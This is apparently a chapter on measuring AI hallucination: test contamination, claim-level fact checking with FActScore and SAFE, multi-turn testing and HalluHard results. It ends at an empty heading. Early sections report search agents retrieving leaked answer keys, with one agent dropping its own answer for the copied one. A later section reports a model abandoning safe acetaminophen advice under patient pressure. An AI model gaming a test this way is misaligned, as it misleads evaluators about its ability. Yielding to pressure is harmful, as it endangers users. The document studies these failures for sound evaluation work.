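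Finding a question online does not prove that a model trained on it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and classed 13.8 percent as contaminated, because the search results contained both a good part of the question's wording and the exact answer. Those questions and answers could have entered a model's training data, and an agent that can search the web could also find them during the test.

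### Finding the test while taking it

Web search makes contamination worse. A test written after a model's training data ends can't be in that data, but an agent searching the web can find a copy posted yesterday. The agent is also likely to search for the question's own wording, which leads straight to such copies.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports how three search agents from the company Perplexity performed on public tests. The agents retrieved copies of test questions with their answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. This happened for about 3 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and about 1 percent of those in SimpleQA. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the copied test and submitted that instead.

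The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, and accuracy on them fell by roughly 15 percent. This is good evidence that the leak raised scores, because it compares the same questions with and without the leak. But even a fall of 15 percentage points on 3 percent of the questions changes the overall score by only about half a point, which hardly matters unless the top two agents are close. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

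Blocking one site does not stop agents from finding leaked test material on others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks anywhere on the web, using medical exams that revision sites and forums have copied for years. They distinguished search results that only pointed to a test's pages from those that contained the question and those that contained both the question and the answer. Only results with both consistently helped the agents. Alibaba's Tongyi agent found such results for 507 of 2,089 questions in the MedMCQA exam and got about 95 percent of those right. Excluding those questions lowers its accuracy from 87 percent to about 85, though the leaked questions may also have been easier.

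A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily mean a highly inflated score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam, MedQA, and scored 99 percent. It scored 97 percent with search switched off. The vendor blog Hyrax (2026) relays a similar result from the software company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63 percent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Closing off the web and the project history cut its score from 87 to 73 percent, whereas the score would have fallen to about 32 percent if the model could not have solved any of those tasks itself.

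In a hallucination test, a leak can be hard to tell from good research. An agent that finds a footballer's birthday in a club's records has done what a user wants. If it finds the birthday in a copy of the test, the measured error rate will be too low, because the agent won't have a copy of the answers when it handles users' questions. A tester can tell the two cases apart only by checking which pages the agent opened, but Wang and colleagues point out that commercial systems return only a summary and a list of addresses.

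The tester can block known copies of the test, or limit the search to pages from before its release. Han and colleagues tried the date limit and got lower scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but Perplexity's date filter may miss pages without a recorded date. The strictest method is to give every agent the same fixed collection of pages. This removes leaks if someone has checked the collection, but it also replaces the product's own search engine, which may cause many of the errors users encounter.

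### Public and private questions

The surest way to protect a test set is to keep its questions private. Almost all of FrontierMath's problems are private, so Epoch AI can let models search the web during the test, as *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains. But outsiders then have to trust the test's owner. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro, which it did not build, because 731 of the tasks were public. Most outsiders could not audit FrontierMath, and its faulty problems counted towards published scores until Epoch AI reviewed them itself.

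Outsiders also need to know who else has seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to nearly all the original problems and solutions, with 50 held back, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in AI. A verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

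If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28 problems the company has than on the 20 withheld from it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18 percent) and 10 of the 20 withheld problems (50 percent), and concludes that there is no evidence of overfitting. This is reassuring, but the wide gap suggests that the withheld problems were easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access. Comparing the gap with that of other companies' models would be a fairer test, and randomly assigning problems to the two groups would be better still.

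Running a private test can expose its questions to the developer, since they normally pass through the developer's servers. When Epoch AI tested a Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), its staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers did not see the problems or watch the system work. An outside tester can ask for the same terms and a promise to delete the records, but can rarely verify that the developer has kept that promise.

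Many testers now publish some questions and withhold the rest. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out ones and 276 from private software, according to the vendor Verdent. Readers can check the quality of the public questions, and a much higher score on them than on the private ones suggests contamination. That comparison is reliable only if the public and private questions are similar, which they aren't if the tester publishes the clearest ones as samples.

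A canary string is a precaution that takes less work. The tester puts the same long, random sequence of characters in every file of the test, and developers who want to exclude the test from training can filter out any page that contains it. If a model can complete the sequence, it was probably trained on the files. But the filtering is voluntary, and it misses copies that lack the string. The string also doesn't stop a search agent from finding the test unless the search tool applies the same filter. OpenAI recommends password protection as well, though anyone with the password can post a copy, as users have done with restricted sets on Hugging Face.

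Rotating the questions limits the damage from any leak. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically writes new questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ended. But if every question changes, the tester can't compare a new error rate with last year's, because the new questions may be harder. By keeping some private questions in both editions, the tester can measure the difference in difficulty.

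### When the best systems all score well

Saturation is easy to recognise when scores approach 100 percent. A system that scores 97 percent on MedQA without search leaves only 3 percent of the questions for other systems to improve on. But wrong answer keys can stop scores from rising much earlier. Leading scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI began its audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Reading those failures is the right check because it shows whether the keys need correcting or the models may have stopped improving.

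Correcting a test can reveal that models already solve most of it. When Epoch AI released the repaired FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 88 percent on Tier 4, which left about five problems unsolved. Epoch AI has since added a set of mathematical problems that nobody had solved when it chose them. It lists those solved since, and as of 29 October 2026, all the solutions were later than the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested. When a solution comes with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, grading it doesn't require an answer key, which could contain errors. Factual questions have no equivalent, so testers have to find harder ones and verify the answers.

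A saturated test can still be useful to the operator of a single product. If an airline's assistant has answered 200 common questions correctly for months, an error after an update is worth knowing about, even though the set can't rank the assistant against its rivals.

### Correcting a test that people already use

Each correction to a test set changes what earlier scores mean. Epoch AI found faults in two problems while running GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro and one earlier run of GPT-5.2 deserved credit for both problems, and three other earlier runs deserved credit for one. Epoch AI updated all the scores. If it had corrected only the newest result, GPT-5.2 Pro would have gained an unjustified 4 percentage points on some other models.

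Testers can rescore systems only if they have kept the systems' original answers. If a question itself has changed, the systems have to answer it again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn them. Epoch AI keeps the first version of FrontierMath available alongside a dated list of changes, so a reader can tell which version an old score belongs to. For a factual test, the list of changes should also give the old and new reference answers and the source for each change, unless that would reveal a private question.

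Disputes over answer keys usually begin with answers from a strong new model that were marked wrong, and its developer has an incentive to complain. If the tester investigates only those complaints, the corrections will tend to favour that model. Reviewers should therefore not know which system gave the disputed answer, and they should also check some questions that nobody has complained about.

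## Checking long answers claim by claim

No single answer key can cover every good reply to a broad request, such as one for information about a lighthouse. Testers usually split the answer into atomic claims, or single checkable statements, and look for evidence for each one. Resaro did something similar with the airline's assistant, but it had reference answers to compare the claims with. For an open-ended question, the tester has to find the evidence after seeing the answer.

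### One paragraph taken apart

Suppose a user plans to visit Harrow Point Lighthouse, an invented place, and asks a chatbot about it. The reply is:

> Harrow Point Lighthouse opened in 1887 and is 31 metres tall. Ruth Calder, a self-taught engineer, designed it. She also built the harbour wall, which a storm destroyed in 1902. It is the loveliest lighthouse on the coast, and you should bring a coat.

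The standard method has six steps.

1. Split the text into claims. The first sentence contains two, the opening year and the height.
2. Restore the context that each claim needs, which researchers call decontextualisation. Nobody can check "She also built the harbour wall" alone, so it becomes "Ruth Calder built the harbour wall at Harrow Point".
3. Drop opinions and anything else that nobody can verify. "The loveliest" is an opinion, and the coat is advice.
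4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim, either on the web or in a chosen source.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
6. Divide the number of unsupported claims by the number of all claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1887 | A register of historic buildings gives 1887 | Supported |
| It is 31 metres tall | The register gives 31 metres | Supported |
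| Ruth Calder designed it | The register names her | Supported |
| Calder was a self-taught engineer | Nothing on her education | Inconclusive |
| Calder built the harbour wall | Port records name her | Supported |
| A storm destroyed the wall in 1902 | A newspaper reports it in 1903 | Contradicted |

Two of the six claims lack support, so the rate is 33 percent. The evidence contradicts only one of those two, so a tester who counts only claims the evidence contradicts would report 17 percent.

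### FActScore and SAFE

The method became popular through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. The score of one answer *y* is

$$f(y)=\frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

A system's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it did not decline to answer. The formula weights every claim equally and assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. Freelancers did the first round of checking for about $4 per biography. Where two of them labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent, depending on the system.

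Min and colleagues also built a program that estimated the score to within 2 points of the human figure, but a program can get the average right while mislabelling many claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Labelling claims at random would have given a score of 50 percent, only about 8 points from the human scores for two of the three systems. No single version of the program came within 2 points for all three. The version that did best on two of them was off by 10 points on the third.

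A system can also score well on FActScore by saying little. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that makes only true claims but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. They leave this problem for later work.

SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, appeared in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a measure of recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted the same measure for their own checker. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *N* the number of all claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Then

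$$P=\frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right), \qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is zero if *S* is zero. With *K* set at 8, the lighthouse answer has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.57. A reply consisting only of "It opened in 1887" would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.125, so its score would be 0.22.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later comparison in which three people with full access to the web labelled 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's program agreed with the majority on 70 percent of the claims, and SAFE agreed on 84 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to FActScore, because it was meant to measure support in Wikipedia, while the annotators could find support anywhere.

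### How much should an answer contain?

The weak point of this kind of recall is *K*, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims that the tested models made on a given type of question. Adding a wordier model to the test can raise the median and lower the other models' recall, even though their answers are the same. *K* also takes no account of which facts the user needed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls the constant "semi-arbitrary" and instead reports the number of supported claims next to the precision. That seems more honest, but *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, still uses the older formula, with GPT-5 as the checker.

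Some researchers instead list the facts that a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) provides such lists for 1,096 prompts. In *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), a program retrieves documents about the question and extracts the facts from them. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, and a weighted version counts important facts more. This is closer to what recall ought to mean, but the score depends on which facts are on the list. For example, if the search returns a page about the lighthouse's paint, the system will lose marks for not mentioning paint.

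Testers should compare answers of similar length. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, the evidence supported 94.5 percent of the claims in those of about 100 words and 90.5 percent in those of about 500. Their experiments suggest that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to draw on less reliable details. A model's hallucination rate on short summaries is probably lower than its rate on long reports.

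### How finely to split

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. This can be split into one claim about each state, but one could go on to extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists".

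Claims like these are nearly always true, so they lower the error rate. If a program also extracted "Harrow Point has a lighthouse", "Ruth Calder was an engineer", "The harbour had a wall" and "A storm destroyed the wall", the lighthouse answer would contain ten claims instead of six. Its unsupported share would fall from 33 to 20 percent, though the text had not changed. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a sentence about a museum on Saint Helena, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Overlap can also raise the error rate if the repeated claim is false.

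Splitters differ widely in how many claims they produce from the same text. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters, all using GPT-4o, on the same Microsoft Copilot answers. Song and colleagues' VeriScore produced the fewest claims, 7,420, and DnD produced the most, 27,717. If each list contained the same 500 false claims, the error rate would be 6.7 percent with VeriScore and 1.8 percent with DnD.

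The claim splitter DnD extracted claims from 97 percent of the sentences that human annotators thought contained none, while VeriScore, another splitter, extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that did contain a claim. About 11 percent of DnD's claims didn't follow from the answer at all, so a tester could blame the chatbot for a claim the splitter added. Metropolitansky and Larson designed this evaluation, and their own splitter, Claimify, had the best overall balance in it.

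Leaving claims whole causes other errors. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use the example that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, a checker that treats the sentence as one claim gives no credit for the rest. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also reports that a model repeatedly marked compound claims as supported after finding evidence for only part of them. Splitting complex claims can therefore help a lot. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting raised a checker's accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on scientific claims, but by only 0.2 points on claims that were already simple.

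TriQua compromises by keeping a core statement together with its qualifiers but grading each part separately, so the France sentence would lose credit only for the year. It also counts repeated parts only once. On 157 biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to the human scores than those of two older methods. But with the researchers' main model, all three methods differed from the human score for a biography by 8 or 9 points on average.

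A splitter's occasional errors may matter less than this choice of how finely to split. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for veterinary answers, reports a manual inspection of 120 splits that found problems in 11, most of them minor, such as a slight shift in meaning or a sentence not fully split. Correcting them hardly changed the overall score. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

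### Missing context and discarded sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson also give an example of a claim that looks complete but isn't. In a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, Jane Doe's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. A splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations." A search might then find that Smith opposes regulating health care, and the checker would mark a true statement as false.

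A reader can't easily spot such gaps in advance, so the researchers measure their effect on the verdict. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts. For all four splitters, roughly one claim in eight got a different verdict with the added context. Some of these changes may be due to the search, since a longer query returns different pages. But the changes are frequent enough to matter when the systems under test differ by only a few points.

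Some sentences have no clear meaning even in context. For example, an answer might say that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, without making clear whether each company did both. Claimify discards a sentence when it can't resolve this kind of ambiguity. This avoids unfair verdicts, but it also lets a system avoid being marked wrong by being vague. The tester should therefore report how many sentences the splitter discarded for each system.

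Removing advice from the check can be more dangerous. *MedScore* (2025), which adapts the method to medical answers, notes that an instruction such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is hard to verify because medical references don't phrase things that way. A tester can leave out advice about a coat, but a wrong instruction about a drug may be the most harmful sentence in the answer. The tester could rewrite the ibuprofen instruction as a claim, such as that ibuprofen is safe for a patient with the stated condition, and check that.

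### When the search finds nothing

A claim can be true even if the checker finds no evidence for it. FActScore's program looks only at the Wikipedia page of the person being described. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't list the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so the program rejected a true claim about the director that the film's page would have confirmed.

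SAFE searches more widely but reads only snippets, the few lines of text a search engine shows for each result. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that the evidence may be in a table, a footnote or a later section of the page, and that an ambiguous snippet can appear to confirm a false claim. On about 120 claims from answers to research questions, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of the verdicts about content, compared with 88 percent for the researchers' own checker, which opens the full documents. The sample is small, but SAFE's reliance on snippets is a plausible explanation for its lower agreement.

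More searches don't necessarily make checking more accurate. SAFE runs five searches per claim by default, and Zhao and colleagues found many duplicate results. Their own checker looks in Wikipedia first and runs one web search if that fails. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 89 percent of the claims, at about a seventh of SAFE's cost. Simpler checkers still take time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, and 100 seconds, to check a typical answer of 14 sentences. At that speed, checking 1,000 answers one after another would take about 28 hours.

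Most checkers put contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". Song and colleagues had people use search results to label 320 claims from model answers. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent and were inconclusive for about 42 percent. The error rate is 45 percent if the inconclusive claims count as errors and 3 percent if they don't.

Two studies tested models on biographies of the same 183 people and got very different results. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision was over 90 percent, while Jafari and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was 13 percent. The larger model should do better, but hardly by that much. Much of the gap probably comes from how Jafari and colleagues checked claims. They accepted a claim only if the passages they had retrieved supported it, and "not supported" was by far their most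 common label. Their 13 percent therefore depends at least as much on the retrieved passages as on the model.

A tester should publish the number of supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims. If the labels are right, the contradicted claims give a rough minimum for the number of false statements, and the contradicted and inconclusive claims together give a rough maximum. People can then investigate a random sample of the inconclusive claims to estimate the true number.

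### True parts, misleading whole

Suppose the lighthouse has been closed to visitors since 2019. Correcting the two bad claims in the chatbot's answer would give it a perfect score, but the user would still travel there and find it closed. The answer encourages the trip by recommending a coat. Claim-by-claim checking misses the omission because it only checks claims the answer makes.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this kind of failure on 6,733 questions. They had a language model write a normal answer to each, then remove the most important fact in one copy and falsify it in another. In one falsified answer, Geronimo belongs to the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore's precision was about the same for the normal answers and those with the key fact missing. It fell by only 5 to 7 percent when the key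 fact was false, because one wrong claim among more than twenty has little effect on the average.

The researchers' remedy is to have a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and to flag the whole answer if any vital claim is wrong or any vital fact is missing. This fits how people use answers, since someone who asks for Geronimo's tribe gains little from twenty true details about his life if the answer gets the tribe wrong or leaves it out. But the result depends on what the model labels as vital, so the tester may need to check those labels by hand too.

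The order of true statements can also mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In their example, Mike's violence comes before a break-up and Amy's outing with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so that Amy appears to have provoked the violence. They then measured how often a checker scores the honest summary above the reordered one. FActScore did so about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. The best existing checker, GPT-4o-mini reading the text as a whole, reached 64 percent. Stronger models might do better when they read the whole text, but they can't help a method that discards the order of the claims before the model sees them.

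The reordered summaries arguably contain a falsehood, because they state or imply that one event followed another. A splitter that kept "the violence began after the outing" as a separate claim could catch it. That would work for dates and sequences, but not for everything a reader infers. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence about a couple's fight and break-up that is literally compatible with the facts but misleads if the man had decided to leave before the fight. The tester needs someone to read the whole answer and ask what a user would conclude from it.

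### From claims to answers

Users read answers, so they may care more about how many answers contain an error than about how many claims are wrong. If a share *e* of claims is wrong and each answer contains *n* independent claims, the share of answers with at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If errors are independent, an answer with 12 claims and a 5 percent error rate per claim has a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of containing at least one error. A lower rate per claim doesn't help much if the answers are longer. Fan and colleagues report that error rates on LongFact have fallen to around 1 percent for the GPT-5 family. With 60 claims per answer, which is about what GPT-4 produced for a biography in 2023, a 1 percent rate would still put at least one error in 45 percent of answers. The checker's mistakes add up in the same way, so a checker that wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims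 would flag 46 percent of fully correct 12-claim answers.

Real errors aren't independent, mainly because some questions are much harder than others. In the 2023 biographies, ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Error rates also depend on the kind of claim. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, found especially high error rates for numbers and dates, so an answer full of statistics is likely to contain several errors.

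One error can also lead to another, but this effect seems weak. Zhao and colleagues found that a wrong claim made the next one only slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no measurable effect on later claims. When they made the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies false and let the model continue, the rest of the text was about as accurate as before. These results concern biographies, where most facts don't depend on each other. A false first step could cause more errors in a calculation or a legal argument.

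When errors cluster, fewer answers usually contain one, but those answers contain more of them. Suppose 100 answers of 12 claims each have an overall error rate of 5 percent, or 60 errors. If 20 of the answers are about obscure subjects and have an error rate of 20 percent, while the other 80 have a rate of 1.25 percent, about 30 percent of the answers would contain an error. If every claim had the same 5 percent chance of being wrong, about 46 percent would. At the extremes, the 60 errors could make up every claim in five answers or be spread over 60 answers with one error each.

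The formula therefore can't replace a count of the answers that contain an error, and that count takes no extra work once the claims are labeled. Testers also have to say how they averaged the error rate per claim. If one answer has 1 error in 2 claims and another has 1 in 18, pooling the claims gives an error rate of 10 percent, while averaging the two answers' rates, as FActScore does, gives 28 percent.

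## Measuring error across a conversation

Suppose the visitor to Harrow Point writes back to the chatbot, "How soon after 1902 did they rebuild the harbour wall?" The visitor is repeating the chatbot's wrong date for the storm, which struck in 1903. The chatbot replies, "Two years later, in 1904." A checker that looks only for the date of the rebuilding will pass this reply because 1904 is correct, but will miss that "two years" is wrong because it is counted from the wrong storm date.

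If a chatbot had not mentioned the wall, the user would have asked it a different second question, perhaps about opening hours. Each system's replies shape what the user asks next, so two systems that start from the same question don't take the same test. A chatbot that gives many details may get harder questions than one that keeps its answers short.

Errors also persist because chatbot software normally sends the model the whole conversation with every new message, and the model can treat its own earlier mistake as fact. The user may correct that mistake, doubt a true answer or introduce a new falsehood.

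Repeated errors complicate the counting. If a chatbot gives the wrong storm date in three replies, it has made one mistake but shown the user three false statements. In *HalluDetect* (2025), which covers legal chatbots, a program looks for hallucinations in each turn, meaning each exchange of a message and a reply. Annotators then search the turns to find where a reported hallucination arose, and they judge several hallucinations in one conversation as separate cases. Locating the turn lets a tester separate new errors from repeated ones. The tester should report both numbers, because the first shows how often the system makes something up and the second shows how often it repeats an earlier error instead of correcting it.

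### Scripts, simulated users and recorded conversations

With a fixed script, the tester writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them in the same order whatever the system replies. This takes few resources and makes systems easy to compare. But "How tall was the wall that Calder built?" makes no sense if the chatbot hasn't mentioned a wall, so the tester has to use general messages, such as "Are you sure?", or ask about subjects the opening question introduced.

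A simulated user is a language model that reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. Its questions fit the replies, but each system gets different questions. The tester also can't prepare an answer key in advance and has to look for evidence afterwards, as with long answers. A simulated user may also behave differently from real users, who misspell names, change the subject and give up.

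Recorded conversations contain real users' messages, but each message after the first responds to the original chatbot's reply. To handle this, a tester can keep the original chatbot's replies in the history and have the new system write only the last one. Every system tested then gets the same text, but has to continue from the original chatbot's mistakes instead of its own.

| Method | Do all systems get the same questions? | Realism | Main costs |
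|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Yes | Low, because the user ignores the replies | Writing the script once |
| Simulated user | Only the opening question | Moderate, because the questions fit but a model wrote them | Running the user model, and finding evidence for every system's answers |
| Recorded conversation, last reply only | Yes | High for the user's messages, lower for the history | Getting permission, removing personal details and writing an answer key |

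A tester can also combine these methods. For example, a simulated user could talk to one system, and the tester could then freeze that conversation and have every other system answer its last question. The systems' answers would again be comparable, but the test would favour or handicap the system that produced the conversation.

### When the user pushes back

Scripts work well for testing whether a system abandons a correct answer under pressure, because objections need little tailoring to the system's replies. *MedPRESS* (2026) uses five-turn scripts to test medical sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a patient who is wrong. In the first turn, the patient describes a situation and states an unsafe belief without applying pressure. The patient then argues from personal experience, says friends and family think the model is being excessive, cites articles or videos, and finally challenges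 the model directly.

In one of its cases, the patient is taking more than one product that contains acetaminophen (paracetamol), a painkiller that is dangerous in excess. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns, then gave in when the patient cited outside material and challenged it, even though its prompt was labelled "non-sycophancy". A test with one question would have recorded only the safe answer. This is a single conversation chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often models give in.

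The script's later messages are deliberately more forceful, so a tester cannot tell whether a model that gives in at the fourth turn is responding to the cited articles, the stronger tone or the accumulated pressure. A separate run that sends the fourth message directly after the first would help distinguish these causes.

Scripts contain only the objections their writers thought of. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compares ready-made objections with ones that the EMBER method generates live against each model. Three similar phrasings, such as "Really? I heard..." followed by another answer, accounted for 85 percent of the failures from the ready-made set. EMBER found different weaknesses in different models. In Qwen-8B, a small model from Alibaba, all the failures in one group came from accusing the model of contradicting itself. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model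 failed when the user partly accepted its answer and then simply stated another one in the same format.

An attack built for one model is useful for finding faults but is a poor way to rank models, because the attacker may have found a better attack against one model than against another. Few real users would go to such lengths, so the resulting failure rate is closer to a worst case than to an everyday error rate.

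A test of pushback should also include users who are right. In the *MedPRESS* cases, the patient starts from an unsafe belief, so holding firm is the correct response and a system that never changed its answer would get full marks. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations in which the user wrongly disputes a true answer and 100 in which the user correctly disputes a false one. System A keeps its true answer in 95 of the first group and accepts the correction in 20 of the second. System B keeps its true answer in 85 and accepts the correction in 80. B ends with the right answer in 165 of the 200 conversations and A in 115, although A does better when the user is wrong.

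### HalluHard, from question to verdict

HalluHard is the most detailed recent test with a simulated user, and its checker did slightly better than SAFE in the comparison above. Fan and colleagues wanted a test that was harder than existing ones and went beyond a single question. The 950 opening questions cover legal cases (250), research (250), medical guidelines (250) and coding (200). The simulated user follows up twice, so each conversation has three replies.

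Every message comes with an instruction to cite sources. In the legal version, each sentence that relies on a legal authority or another outside source must end with a citation. The simulated user must write one natural question that a lawyer or law student might ask next. The question must build on the conversation and focus on specific precedents or principles.

The project's website illustrates the process with a conversation about hallucination. The user asks what it means for language models to "hallucinate", then for a simple benchmark to test it. The system recommends SimpleQA, cites the paper by Wei and colleagues, and describes the test's questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". In the third message, the user complains that this benchmark is rather simplistic and asks about open-ended answers.

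The checker handles each reply in four steps.

1. It extracts the claims that have a citation attached, leaving out expressions of uncertainty.
2. It picks up to five of them at random.
3. It searches the web for the cited source and compares the details, such as the title, year and page numbers.
4. If the source exists as described, the checker opens the full text, including PDFs, and looks for support for the claim.

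A claim that fails either the third or the fourth step counts as a hallucination. The SimpleQA claim passes the third step, because the paper is real and the citation is correct, but fails the fourth, because Wei and colleagues required answers that do not change over time. A checker that confirmed only that the paper exists would have missed this error.

Code needs a different method because a web search may find nothing for a function that the system defined earlier in the same reply. The judge model therefore reads the whole reply and flags it if it contains at least one nonexistent package, wrong installation instruction or misused function.

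To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three non-coding fields. With three replies per conversation and five claims per reply, that gives at most 1,500 claims per field, enough to keep the margin of error to a few percentage points. For coding, they used all 200 conversations, or 600 replies. The web searches for judging ten replies cost about $0.11, and the rest of the cost is for running the judge model, GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on.

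### What search changes

These are the hallucination rates, in percent, for some of the 17 configurations. "Thinking" means that the model reasons through intermediate steps before it replies.

| System | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
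| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

Larger and newer models within a family hallucinate less. Search halves Claude's average hallucination rate, but it helps mainly in research and medicine. With search, Claude's rate was 3 points higher in coding and GPT-5.2's was 2 points higher in law, though differences that small could be chance.

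The average combines two units, because the first three columns count claims and the coding column counts whole replies. Without coding, the averages are 30.6 percent for Claude with search and 45.7 percent for GPT-5.2 with search, so Claude's lead grows from 8 points to 15. The project's website lists the strongest configurations of both models at around 30 percent, which is about right for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2.

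These rates are far higher than the roughly 1 percent that the GPT-5 family gets on LongFact, but much of the gap must come from HalluHard's design. Its questions cover specialist topics, and a claim passes only if the source the system cited supports all of it, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails. Claude's 60 percent without search therefore does not mean that 60 percent of its statements were false.

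Separating the two kinds of failure makes the numbers more informative. Fan and colleagues report that content failures, where the cited source does not support the claim, far outnumber reference failures, where the source doesn't exist as cited. But the published judging instructions for law mark the content as failed whenever the reference fails, and the instructions for research are similar, so the two counts overlap. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate isolates the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. For the research questions, this gives:

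| System | Source not found as cited | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both GPT-5.2 and Claude. It also halved Claude's unsupported claims that cited a real source, but hardly changed GPT-5.2's. This comparison slightly understates GPT-5.2's improvement, because it had more real sources to misreport with search on. Among claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66 to 49 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 74 to 24 percent for Claude.

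The remaining difference may come more from the sources than from how carefully the models read them. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Claude's approach may suit a student who wants a reliable overview, but a researcher who needs the original paper can't tell from the overall rate whether Claude does as well when it has to cite one.

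More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On legal questions without web search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 percent at low effort, 33.5 percent at medium and 25.7 percent at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every level. Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning increases risk by producing longer replies with more claims. Longer replies would raise the rate per claim only if the extra claims were less reliable than the others.

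### Do errors build up?

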